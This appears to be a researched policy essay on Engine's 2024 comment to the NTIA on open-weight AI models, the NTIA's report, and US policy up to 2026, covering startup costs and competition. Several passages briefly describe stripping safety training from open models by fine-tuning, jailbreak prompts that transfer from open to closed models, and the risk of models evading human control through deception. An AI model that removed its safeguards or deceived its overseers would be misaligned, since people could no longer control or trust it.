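# Engine's 2024 comment to the NTIA on open-weight AI models and startups

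## The 2024 federal consultation on open-weight AI models

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public what the government should do about AI models that anyone can download. It received more than 300 comments, including one from Engine, a small non-profit in Washington that speaks for technology startups. In a four-page filing of March 27, Engine (2024) argued that open models make it cheaper to start an AI company, and that the law should depend on how people use AI rather than on whether a model is open or closed. In its report to the President that July, the NTIA advised against restricting open models for the time being.

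### What changes when the weights are public

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The model's weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The developer sets them through training, which involves running the model on a huge number of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Someone who has the file of weights and the software to run it effectively has the model.

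If a developer keeps that file private, the model is closed. Customers use it through a website or an API, an interface that sends their requests to a model running on someone else's computers. An open-weight model is one whose file the developer posts for anyone to download. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had all released such models by mid-2024, though not always their most advanced ones, according to NTIA's report from the consultation, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

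Once a developer releases the weights, other people can change the model. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Without new data, they can also store the weights with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine, remove weights that contribute little, or merge several models into one. All this takes much less skill, money and compute (chips and computing time) than training a model from scratch, and the NTIA expected the gap to widen. These lower requirements help small companies that want a model for their own trade. They also help people with bad intentions, who can use fine-tuning to remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model and then share the altered copy.

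Users also get past closed models' safeguards with cleverly written prompts, and sometimes by fine-tuning through an API. The NTIA still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer such safeguards overall.

A developer who publishes a model's weights also gives up the ability to monitor or moderate how people use the model, or to withdraw it. Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, can delete a file, but anyone who already has it can send it to others. The French company Mistral released the weights of its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator who could remove them.

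Users can also run an open-weight model on their own or rented machines, so a hospital or bank can use AI without sending its records to the developer. But because the developer never sees the requests, it cannot spot harmful ones.

How easily a released model can be recalled depends partly on its size. A small model can run on a personal computer, out of anyone else's reach. Large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, and the NTIA noted that this affects how well takedown requests and other legal tools work. A government that acted after a release would therefore have some control over the largest models, but it could not count on removing every copy.

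Openness is also a matter of degree. Besides the weights, a developer can publish all or some of the code, training data and documentation. A license can forbid certain uses, though such terms are hard to enforce. Some arrangements fall between open and closed. Under structured access, selected people, such as vetted researchers, can use a model in set ways, but the general public cannot download it. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually so that problems have time to appear. A company can also adapt an open-weight model and sell the result as a closed product. Many startups would fall into this last group, which makes it hard to divide the industry into open and closed camps. Engine similarly said in its filing that documentation, weights and license terms all affect how useful a model is to a startup.

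### Why the government asked

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of October 30, 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Section 4.6 dealt with models whose weights are widely available. The White House saw "substantial benefits to innovation" in such releases but also "substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the NTIA, 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and then send the President a report with policy recommendations.

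The NTIA could therefore advise, but it had no power to restrict a model. Only Congress or a part of government with the legal authority to do so could have limited releases. Section 4.2 of the order told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company that met these reporting requirements could still publish its weights.

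Section 4.6 did not cover every open-weight model. It covered "dual-use foundation models", and the order's definition of these has several parts, all of which a model must meet:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, which here means weights;
- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
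- it performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order listed three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, which makes sense if users can remove them.

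Read strictly, the definition is narrow. A seven-billion-parameter model that a startup fine-tunes to sort invoices falls well outside it. But the NTIA also invited comments on models outside the definition, and its report used "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms. The scope matters for Engine's case because a rule aimed at a few dangerous models would affect small companies very differently from a rule aimed at open models in general.

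### The request for comment

The NTIA opened the consultation on February 26, 2024, by publishing the notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The docket number was NTIA-2023-0009. Commenters had 30 days, until March 27, which is the date on Engine's filing.

The NTIA described both benefits and risks in its notice. It wrote that small businesses, universities and underfunded entrepreneurs were already using open-weight models, and that concentrating access in a few organizations could hold back innovation. The risks it mentioned included disinformation campaigns and fake intimate images made without consent. It also raised the concern that attackers could use open models to work out how to break closed ones. Researchers had recently found that prompts built to defeat the safeguards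 of open models often worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude too. If so, releasing a model can also create risks for people who never use it.

The NTIA asked nine numbered questions, most with several sub-questions. It began with definitions, asking whether weights count as "widely available" once a certain number of parties have them, and suggested 10,000 or a million as possible cutoffs. It also asked how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. If the lag is short, keeping one company's weights private only briefly delays others from getting the same abilities, whereas a long lag lets the government study a dangerous ability in closed models before everyone has it.

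The NTIA next asked commenters to compare the risks of public weights with those of closed models and other software, and to describe the benefits of public weights, including those for competition. It asked about technical safeguards, and whether anyone could regain control of weights after a release, at what cost and how reliably. It also asked whether policy on open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, was a good guide to policy on weights. Its questions on regulation covered what the government should support or restrict, whether sites such as Hugging Face should refuse models that fail safety standards, and whether some people should be denied access entirely. It also asked whether the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would remain a useful measure of risk as fine-tuning became cheaper.

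Commenters could choose which questions to answer. Engine focused on costs, competition and the form of regulation, the topics closest to its members' interests, and skipped most of the technical questions.

The NTIA (2024) announced on April 5 that it had received 332 written comments, and repeated the number in its July report. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, counted 362. Neither body explained the difference. The NTIA's figure is the better one to use because the agency ran the consultation.

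Engine was one of many commenters. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* includes comments from Meta, Google, Microsoft and IBM, as well as Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Most of them favored openness. That is weak evidence about the docket as a whole, since the Open Source Initiative is itself an advocate and picked the comments it found compelling. Its list also includes some more cautious comments. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wanted the government to set risk categories and thresholds, with required safety measures tied to test results. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton asked the government to look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and other existing technology already pose. The NTIA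 later used marginal risk in its own report.

### Engine and its funders

Engine grew out of the fight over two online copyright bills in 2011 and 2012. Stand Together's *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy* dates its founding to 2011, and Engine held a launch party in San Francisco that December. Engine's *2023 Annual Report* gives the founding year as 2012, perhaps because the bills were defeated that January.

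Engine has two legal arms. According to its website, the Engine Research Foundation does research and public education, and Engine Advocacy lobbies officials and lawmakers. Engine Advocacy filed the comment.

In the filing Engine described itself as working with "a community of thousands" of startups across the country. This is a network, not a voting membership, and The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google* (2018) found that Engine charged no dues and that "members" simply identified themselves as such. In 2023 Engine's staff of six published profiles of 33 companies and organizations in 19 states, arranged 18 meetings between startups and members of Congress for an annual event, and brought eight founders to Washington to lobby for a federal privacy law. Engine also runs surveys, organizes open letters and files briefs in court. It had already sent comments on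 AI to the White House, the Copyright Office and the NTIA in 2023. Engine's contact with founders gives it real knowledge of their concerns, but its filing is not a poll of startups.

Large technology companies are prominent among Engine's funders. In its annual report, Engine named the donors that had recently given $10,000 or more, but not how much each gave: Amazon, Google, Meta, Pinterest, Reddit, the Consumer Technology Association (a trade group), the Marion Ewing Kauffman Foundation and the Stand Together Foundation. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Engine Advocacy* show that the lobbying arm had revenue of about $1.38 million in 2023 and $812,000 in 2024, nearly all of it from contributors the filings do not name. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), which lists the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team,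 includes Engine Advocacy but gives no amounts.

Engine's ties to Google are old and have drawn criticism. Its three founders had all worked there. In 2018, *The Lobbyist in the Garage*, a report by the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, called Engine "little more than a creation" of Google. The Intercept reported that an invitation to the 2011 launch party credited a Google policy director with starting the project, and that guests replied to a Google employee's work address. Engine answered that the director had helped it get going but was not a founder and never held a formal role. It also pointed to cases where it had taken different positions from Google, above all in 2014, when it backed strict net neutrality rules and Google was more muted. The Campaign for Accountability itself got major funding from Oracle, which was then in a long legal fight with Google. Oracle denied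 any part in the report.

Two of the donors, Google and Meta, had a direct stake in the NTIA's question. Both had released open-weight models, and both submitted their own comments. Google also kept its strongest models closed, so Engine's request that the government favor neither type suited its interests in both. None of this shows that a donor shaped the filing, and Engine says that it operates independently of its funders and takes its direction from startups. Startups could also have good reasons to want cheap models, whoever funds Engine. But the overlap between the donors' interests and Engine's position is a reason to check its claims about costs and competition against other evidence rather than accept them because it speaks for startups.

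## What Engine argued for startups

Engine began its filing by arguing that the government should consider how AI policy would affect startups, because they produce a disproportionate share of the innovations behind economic growth and account for "virtually all net new job creation".

### Jobs, capital and the price of compute

For the claim about jobs, Engine cited two studies based on US Census Bureau records of private employers. In *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2014) found that new firms created an average of 2.9 million jobs a year between 1980 and 2010, while the private sector's net gain was only about 1.4 million a year. Firms at least a year old must therefore have had a net loss of about 1.5 million jobs a year, which is the arithmetic behind Engine's phrase.

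But Decker and colleagues warned that it is "misleading" to conclude from these numbers that startups create all net new jobs. Employers of every kind created about 16.3 million jobs a year, so many other groups of growing firms could also account for the whole net gain. New firms also have no jobs to lose in their first year, so the later years matter more. By the fifth year, failures have eliminated about half the jobs that a typical year's new firms began with. The survivors grow enough that the group still employs about 80% of its original number, but most of that growth comes from a few very fast-growing firms, and the typical survivor hardly grows at all.

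These figures cover every new business with at least one employee, including corner shops, but Engine represents "high-technology, growth-oriented" companies. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and colleagues (2017) give Engine better support in *High Growth Young Firms*. They added revenue from tax returns to more than 80% of the Census Bureau's firm records, and found that the firms whose output grows fastest are disproportionately young and contribute far more than their share to output and productivity growth. Since 2000, such firms have made up a larger share of activity in high-tech industries than in most others.

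A fairer version of Engine's opening would be that a small number of young companies matter a great deal and are hard to pick out in advance. This is still a good reason to keep it cheap to start a company. Decker and colleagues also found that new firms fell from 12.0% of all firms in the late 1980s to 10.6% just before the 2007–2009 recession, a decline they did not fully explain. Neither study covered AI or open source.

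Engine also wrote that AI startups have less money than their established rivals, and that compute is their largest cost, with some spending more than 80% of the capital they have raised on it. The figure comes from *Navigating the High Cost of AI Compute* (2023), by Guido Appenzeller and colleagues at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was also among the commenters. They wrote that they had "seen many companies" spend that much, which Engine more cautiously changed to "some". They gave no names, count or sample, and the figure is an investor's impression from April 2023, when AI chips were scarce.

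Appenzeller and colleagues explained why training costs so much. A language model handles text in tokens, short pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two calculations per weight for each token, and training it takes about six. Training requires far more computation mainly because it involves vastly more text. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has about 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on roughly 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 calculations. They estimated that the compute for one perfectly efficient training run would cost $560,000, and cited other estimates of up to $4.6 million. Processing a thousand tokens with the finished model cost a small fraction of a cent.

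### What an open model saves

Engine's second argument was that open weights lower the cost of entry for startups. Once someone has paid to train a model and published the weights, other companies can copy them for almost nothing. A startup that wants to detect when an elderly person falls, for instance, can spend its money on that problem instead of on general training. More companies can then try, and customers get useful products sooner. Engine added that researchers would benefit too, and that a better understanding of AI would help lawmakers avoid overbroad rules.

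The argument is sound for a company that would otherwise have to train a model. But the 80% figure does not show how much such a company would save, because it includes the cost of running models as well as training them. A startup that downloads a model still has to pay for chips each time a customer uses it, and for any fine-tuning.

Many startups would never train a large model anyway. Appenzeller and colleagues advised founders that they could usually start with a hosted service, which runs a model for them and charges by use. This was often cheaper than running their own, and they had seen companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue still doing it. Some hosts offer open models and others closed ones. By choosing an open model, these companies save the difference in price between the two, not the cost of a training run. The difference could be large, since any host can offer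 an open model and compete on price, but neither Engine nor Appenzeller and colleagues measured it.

Engine argued instead from history, writing that open source software had helped cut the cost of starting a software company by "multiple orders of magnitude" (a hundredfold or more) and that "we should expect the same impact" from openness in AI. It cited *Tools to Compete* (2023), a study it had written with the research arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. The two groups surveyed founders and organizations that support startups, and checked which tools a sample of companies in Engine's network used. Every startup they surveyed used at least three online tools.

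These surveys measured how many startups used the tools, not how much money the tools saved. For the savings, Engine and CCIA Research Center cited a 2015 report in which the research firm CB Insights said the cost of starting a company had fallen from $5 million in 2000 to less than $5,000, a thousandfold drop. The founders they quoted remembered much smaller drops. Sedale Turbovsky, who runs the grant search company OpenGrants, put the cost at $10,000 to $20,000 "not all that long ago" and about $3,000 at the time of the study, a three- to sevenfold drop. Another founder recalled a drop from tens of thousands of dollars to a few thousand. The founders may have been thinking of a later starting point than 2000, but their accounts do not support a thousandfold drop.

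Most of the tools were commercial services, such as cloud hosting, office software and payment processing, rather than open source. Companies offered them free or at a discount in the hope that startups would become paying customers. Amazon and Google, both donors to Engine, supplied many of them. Open source came up mainly in a category it shared with code-sharing sites such as GitHub, which 93% of the startups used. When CCIA (2023) announced the study, it used the findings to warn that regulating the larger firms behind these tools could cost startups $3,000 per employee per year.

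*Tools to Compete* is therefore decent evidence that startups benefit from cheap building blocks, but a closed model at a low price would be one too. The comparison with software is also weak because sharing a finished AI model removes less of the total cost. Ordinary software usually costs very little to run, while a large AI model needs expensive chips every time it runs.

The filing's examples do not fill this gap. Engine linked to nine of its own startup profiles, including a company that monitors the health of bees, a lender that tries to counter bias and a company that teaches people to play games. It presented them as users of AI but did not say that any of them relied on open weights. Seven of the profiles are older than ChatGPT. A comparison of one company's costs with and without an open model would have been more useful to the NTIA than all nine profiles. One footnote cites an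 article about eight startups built on open source AI, but Engine did not name them or describe what they saved. It said that some startups build their own models, some license other companies' models, some fine-tune open ones and some mix these approaches, but it did not say how many do each.

### Rules for uses

Engine's third argument was that AI regulation should be "tailored to use". Its example was racial discrimination, which civil rights law forbids with or without AI. If a bank's model unfairly rejects Black applicants, they suffer the same harm whether the bank downloaded an open model or pays for access to a closed one, and the Justice Department can act in both cases. A special rule for open models would not cover the bank with the closed model, and it would burden companies that use open models harmlessly. Engine concluded that open source AI "does not need special or additional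 rules".

Engine made cautious claims about the safety benefits of openness. It wrote that open models "may have marginal benefits" for finding and fixing the causes of biased results, and that openness can help people find security risks and share solutions. It called closed systems "not a panacea" for security, which is a weaker claim than saying open systems are safer.

Discrimination is a favorable example for this argument. The authorities can usually find a bank that discriminates, and a court can order it to stop and compensate the victims. Enforcement after the fact works much less well when the user is anonymous or abroad, or when the harm is too great for compensation to mean much. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but a government would want to stop the attempt, not just punish it. A developer that has published its weights can no longer watch for such an attempt or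 cut the user off.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), also wanted rules for how AI is used, but it addressed the weapons problem. Its own comment to the NTIA pointed out that instructions for making bombs are already online, and argued that it would be inconsistent to treat an AI model that provides them differently from a search engine that finds them. It added that when bank robbers began to use getaway cars, the government strengthened law enforcement rather than banning cars.

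The comparison with a search engine only works if the model gives no more help than the search engine does. The Center seems to have recognized this, because it asked the NTIA to concentrate on the added risk of open models. It wanted oversight and research to focus on cases where open models make seriously dangerous tasks much easier than other models do. Even then, it said, restricting the technology is not necessarily the right response.

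### What Engine asked for and what it left out

Engine's requests were mild. It asked policymakers to be "very clear-eyed" about how "policy-related barriers" to open resources would affect startups, and not to favor either open or closed systems. It did not name any ban, license requirement or export control for the government to reject. It also did not ask for subsidies or exemptions for open models, which would have been hard to reconcile with its call for equal treatment.

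The Center for Data Innovation was much more direct, urging the government to "refrain from imposing restrictions" on open models and to oppose rules on developing and sharing models, as well as limits on moving weights across borders. Its main precedent was the United States' restrictions on exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. The government also investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for publishing PGP, a free encryption program, but later dropped the case. The Center argued that such controls had hurt American users and businesses without keeping encryption from bad actors. It predicted that if the United States restricted open models, China and other countries would supply them instead.

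Like Engine, the Center wanted the government to "neither penalize nor favor" open models, but it also said which policies this ruled out. Engine's wording leaves a gap, because a rule can treat open and closed models identically on paper and still make open releases impossible. For example, if every developer had to be able to shut down all copies of its model, a company with a closed model could comply, but one that had published its weights could not. Engine would presumably have objected to such a rule, but it gave the NTIA no argument against one.

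Engine also left out the security questions at the center of the consultation. It did not mention weapons, marginal risk, or the fact that a developer cannot undo a release.

Two days before the filing, Engine signed *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter to the Secretary of Commerce from 23 organizations, including ITIF, and 24 academics. The signatories wanted policy to depend on clear evidence of marginal risk. To judge whether open models help disinformation campaigns, they wrote, the government should compare them with closed image generators and with older tools such as Photoshop. They accepted that openness can make some risks worse, but warned that broad export controls on weights could hold back innovation, might be impractical and could violate constitutional protections for speech, which courts had extended to encryption code.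 They added that a licensing system could hurt small firms most.

Two days after the filing, in *Openness in AI beneficial for startups, innovation* (2024), Engine acknowledged the worry that "bad actors" would exploit open models. It argued that U.S. restrictions were "not the right approach" because other countries would continue to have open models. The filing alone does not show how firmly Engine opposed restrictions.

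But neither the Center nor Engine, in any of these documents, addressed the fact that a release is permanent. This is a serious omission for an argument that relies on regulating use, because if the rules prove too weak, the government can tighten them but cannot recall the weights. The point about other countries partly answers this, since an American restriction achieves little if an equally capable foreign model is available. How much this helps Engine depends on how good the foreign models are.

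### Engine's later statements

Engine welcomed the NTIA's report in its *Startup News Digest 08/02/24* (2024) and noted that the agency wanted to keep monitoring risks. It summarized its own comment as saying that policymakers "should support—not restrict" open source AI resources that promote growth. This summary is clearer than anything in the filing, and is in some tension with the filing's request that the government favor neither type of system.

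A week later, Engine was opposing SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent "critical harms" such as the creation of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its *Startup News Digest 08/09/24* (2024) called these harms "unlikely", without giving evidence, and objected to the bill's approval process and the liability it placed on developers. The bill also covered developers of closed models, but Engine was particularly concerned about its effect on open ones.

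By July 2026 Engine was more willing to accept some restrictions. In *Predictable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* (2026), it responded to two disputes. In June the Trump administration had issued export control directives over alleged security risks in two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both models offline for almost three weeks. Then the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. Some officials said Moonshot had built it through illegitimate distillation, by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's most powerful model. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the administration made this accusation while still backing open-weight models in general.

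Engine argued that distillation and open source are separate issues. It wrote that distillation is a way to train a model, while open source is a way to distribute one, and that developers of closed models use distillation too. But it said that the government's safety and security concerns "have merit", and that export controls, sanctions and import restrictions "could be valid tools". It asked for a predictable and accountable process for using them, with responses in proportion to the risk.

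In March 2024, Engine rejected domestic restrictions and signed a letter opposing broad export controls. The 2026 statement does not reverse those positions, since a narrow control on one company or model could be consistent with both. But Engine moved from calling restrictions the wrong approach to discussing when the government might use them.

Engine still supported open models as strongly as before. Its *Startup News Digest 07/31/26* (2026) again described them as especially important to startups because of their lower costs, flexibility and control. But Engine now worried at least as much about whether a startup's tools would still be available the next month. Open weights could help with this. In the June dispute, a startup running a downloaded model on its own machines could have kept using it even if the developer took its service offline, although a ban on Chinese models could still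 make using a Chinese one illegal.

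## What the NTIA concluded, compared with Engine's requests

In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open-weight models for the time being, which was the immediate result Engine wanted. But its reasons had little to do with startups. It found too little evidence about the risks to justify restrictions, and it wanted the government to gather that evidence and be ready to restrict the models if the evidence justified it.

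### Which risks count

The NTIA looked only at marginal risks and benefits. To count, a risk or benefit had to meet three conditions:

- its size differs depending on whether the weights of a dual-use foundation model are public or private;
- it is greater than what smaller AI models and other technologies, such as search engines, already produce;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models already in circulation.

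The last condition matters mainly for restrictions, which work best on models that developers have not yet released.

The agency used this test to avoid stricter rules for open models than for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Engine's request was close to this, but it asked for equal treatment regardless of openness, not only where the risks and benefits are similar. The NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another.

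The NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. (An endnote offered AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a possible counterexample.) An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. But the agency thought that future models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on specialized data. It was also unsure about the risk of cyberattacks, since criminals can already get hacking tools for free. As evidence of risk, it cited research showing that anyone could strip the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

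The NTIA's clearest finding of added harm concerned sexual images of children and fake intimate images of adults. Open models let people make realistic ones in huge numbers, which the NTIA judged to be worse than what closed models and older tools allowed. One of the main models involved, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million weights, far below the executive order's threshold of tens of billions. If small models can do this damage, it is not a marginal risk of large ones under the agency's own test, but the NTIA counted it anyway. Elsewhere, it used the same example to show that a badly scoped restriction could miss important harms.

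The NTIA also considered discrimination, Engine's main example, and agreed that the same civil rights laws apply to open and closed models. But it added that users can remove an open model's safeguards against bias, and that there may be nobody monitoring the results. It wanted more research on whether this makes discrimination worse.

The agency acknowledged a serious difficulty with the test. Most research covers models that are already released, so it cannot directly measure what a future release would add. The evidence needed to justify a restriction might therefore become available only after the release, when a restriction can do much less.

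### Restrict, monitor or promote

The NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict weights through bans, export controls, licenses or mandatory staged releases. This might keep a model trained on biological data away from terrorists, or slow down rival countries. But it would also hinder safety research and might push investment abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries kept releasing similar models. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

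Alternatively, the government could leave open models alone or actively promote them, for example through subsidies and its own purchasing. This would burden developers least. The agency objected that it would leave the government less able to understand or prepare for new risks, and that promotion could make some of those risks worse.

The NTIA chose the remaining policy, which was to monitor the risks and build the capacity to respond. It admitted that this would be expensive for the government and that reporting duties could be costly "especially for smaller companies", a concern in line with Engine's focus on startups.

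The agency favored waiting partly because it would produce information, while a ban would cut off much of the research that could show whether a ban was needed. This is a good argument if the government can spot a dangerous ability before it appears in an open model, but otherwise the information comes too late to be of much use.

The public fact sheet that the NTIA (2024) issued with its report presented the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available. The report itself is more balanced. In it, the agency concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

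### How the monitoring would work

The NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crossed one. Much of the evidence would come from closed models, because they were usually ahead and their capabilities were a good guide to what open models would do later. The agency therefore recommended encouraging audits of the leading closed models, and requiring them where appropriate and where the law allowed. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models need testing before a developer publishes their weights.

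The NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between an ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones. For example, if closed models learn to do something dangerous in January and open models can do it by October, the government has nine months to study the problem and respond.

Commenters disagreed about how far open models lagged behind closed ones in 2024. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated the lag at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, said the lag was shrinking, since an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta answered that no general estimate was possible. The NTIA did not choose among these figures and wrote only of "months or years".

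The shorter estimates are a problem for the NTIA's plan. The executive order allowed about nine months for the consultation and report alone. A government working at that speed could use up all its lead time before it had drafted a rule, and it would have no lead time if an open model got a dangerous ability first.

The agency also doubted that a model's size was a good guide to its risk. Llama 3 8B, with eight billion weights, beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests, though only the larger model met the order's size threshold. The NTIA wanted the government to also consider factors such as a model's training data, its number of users, and its performance on particular tasks.

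In an appendix, the NTIA gave an example of how a threshold might work. The risk is that a model helps someone in the United States build a weapon. Experts would track how much training that person needs, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get. A grid then gives the possible responses for each combination:

- If the person needs a doctorate and the materials are heavily regulated, the government does nothing.
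- If a master's degree is enough and a specialty supplier sells the materials without legal restrictions, the government considers restricting either certain classes of models or the materials.
- If an average person could do it even with heavily regulated materials, the only response in the grid is to restrict models, including access to closed ones.

The agency stressed that this was a template, not a proposal for real thresholds. Still, the last case shows a limit of Engine's approach. Making the weapon is already illegal and the government already controls the materials, so only the model is left to restrict.

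### Where Engine and the NTIA agreed

The two documents overlap a good deal on what to do in 2024, and much less on what might come later.

| Issue | Engine, March 2024 | NTIA, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of starting an AI company | Open models cut it by a lot | Open models can cut it, but other resources matter too |
| Restrictions now | Warned about barriers without naming any | Advised against them |
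| Restrictions later | Did not discuss them | Possible if marginal risks substantially outweigh benefits |
| Where to intervene | How people use AI | Often downstream of the weights, sometimes at the weights |
| Audits | Did not discuss them | Encourage them, and require some |
| Help for open models | Favor neither type | Consider subsidies |
| Permanence of a release | Did not discuss it | A main reason to look for early warnings |

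The NTIA agreed with Engine about the value of intervening downstream. It thought that better email filters, controls on dangerous materials or stricter moderation of websites would often reduce risk more than a rule about model weights. It also said that restricting models would place substantial burdens on open development and "should require significant evidence of risk". But it treated regulation of uses as one tool among several, while Engine offered it as the general answer.

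The NTIA also went further than Engine in supporting openness. It suggested subsidies and pointed to the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public program to give researchers computing power and data. Engine had not asked for subsidies, though its members would probably have welcomed cheaper or better open models.

### Doubts about competition

On startups, the NTIA accepted most of Engine's case and improved on it. It noted that an open model can save a company both the cost of training its own model and the price of using someone else's. It also pointed out, as Engine's filing had not, that a company selling access to a closed model can cut off a startup that threatens its business, and that a startup that has downloaded a model keeps it and can move it to another cloud provider.

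But the NTIA doubted the larger claim that openness makes the AI industry competitive. Training an advanced model is expensive, about $100 million for GPT-4 by the estimate it cited, while copying one is cheap. Industries with costs like these tend to end up with a few dominant firms. Free weights also don't close the gap in computing power: Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. The NTIA concluded that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, though they could increase competition among the products built on them.

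The NTIA also worried that open weights could make it look as if many AI companies were competing when a few firms still control most of the chips and skilled staff. A large company can use openness to strengthen its position by getting others to build on its technology and benefiting from their free improvements. In an endnote, the agency quoted a 2021 argument that Google and Facebook had done this with TensorFlow and PyTorch, their free tools for building AI. Both companies (Facebook is now Meta) fund Engine, which did not address this possibility.

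Engine wrote that openness would bolster competition "in the AI ecosystem", but the NTIA's analysis supports that claim for only part of the industry. A startup selling software to dentists, for example, can benefit from a cheap open model even if three companies control the most advanced models.

### Engine's influence on the report

The NTIA cited Engine's filing in two of its 286 endnotes. Endnote 182 quotes Engine's statement that openness helps with the expensive parts of building models. The agency uses the quote to support its point about lower upfront costs, alongside similar comments from the research organization RAND and the Abundance Institute.

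Endnote 166, one of two places where Engine appears in the NTIA's report, quotes its remark that documentation, weights and license terms affect how useful an open model is. The NTIA used the remark to support a caveat to Engine's own case, that the benefits of open weights may depend on whether data, compute, staff and funding are also available.

The report also cites the joint letter Engine signed two days before its filing. The letter appears in three endnotes, once in support of the marginal-risk approach, but more than a dozen other commenters, including Meta and Microsoft, had also recommended that approach.

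The NTIA's citations show that someone at the agency read Engine's comment and found it useful, but not that the comment changed the outcome. Stability AI, Intel, IBM and others made the same argument about costs, and the NTIA based its final recommendation mostly on the lack of evidence about risks, which Engine did not discuss.

### Federal policy after the report

The NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It considered the executive order's reporting requirements for powerful models a significant step towards better evidence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than six months after the NTIA's report, removing the basis for those requirements.

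That same month, the outgoing Biden administration had issued an export rule on "AI diffusion" that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released that July, moved federal policy towards promoting open models. It praised them because startups can use them "without being dependent on a closed model provider", an argument the NTIA had made a year earlier. FedScoop reported that the administration left the choice between open and closed release to the developer, but wanted the government to create a "supportive environment" for open models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, the plan also gave the NTIA the job of bringing interested groups together to encourage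 small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. This is much closer to what Engine wanted than a monitoring program is.

The government later set up something that resembles part of the NTIA's plan. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the security risks of AI. It gives the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In August the administration showed AI companies its framework for testing models. The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) in the Wall Street Journal. Developers submit these models voluntarily, and open-weight models from American companies are exempt.

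The NTIA might have approved of testing the best closed models, which is a sensible way to learn what open models will soon be able to do. But the agency had also wanted some models tested before their weights became public, and the exemption doesn't require that. Xinhua added that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump, but that would be too late to prevent copying of a model already released.

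The exemption also departs from Engine's 2024 position, this time in favor of open models. Engine had asked for policy that treats open and closed models alike, but the framework places more demands on closed ones.

It is hard to judge how much the testing adds to public knowledge. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. No agency appears to have published the set of risks, warning signs and thresholds that the NTIA recommended. The monitoring system therefore seems to be only partly in place, more so for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

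In August 2026 the White House named 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that open-weight AI was not among them. The omission restricts nobody, but it seems inconsistent with the Action Plan, which had credited open models with "geostrategic value".

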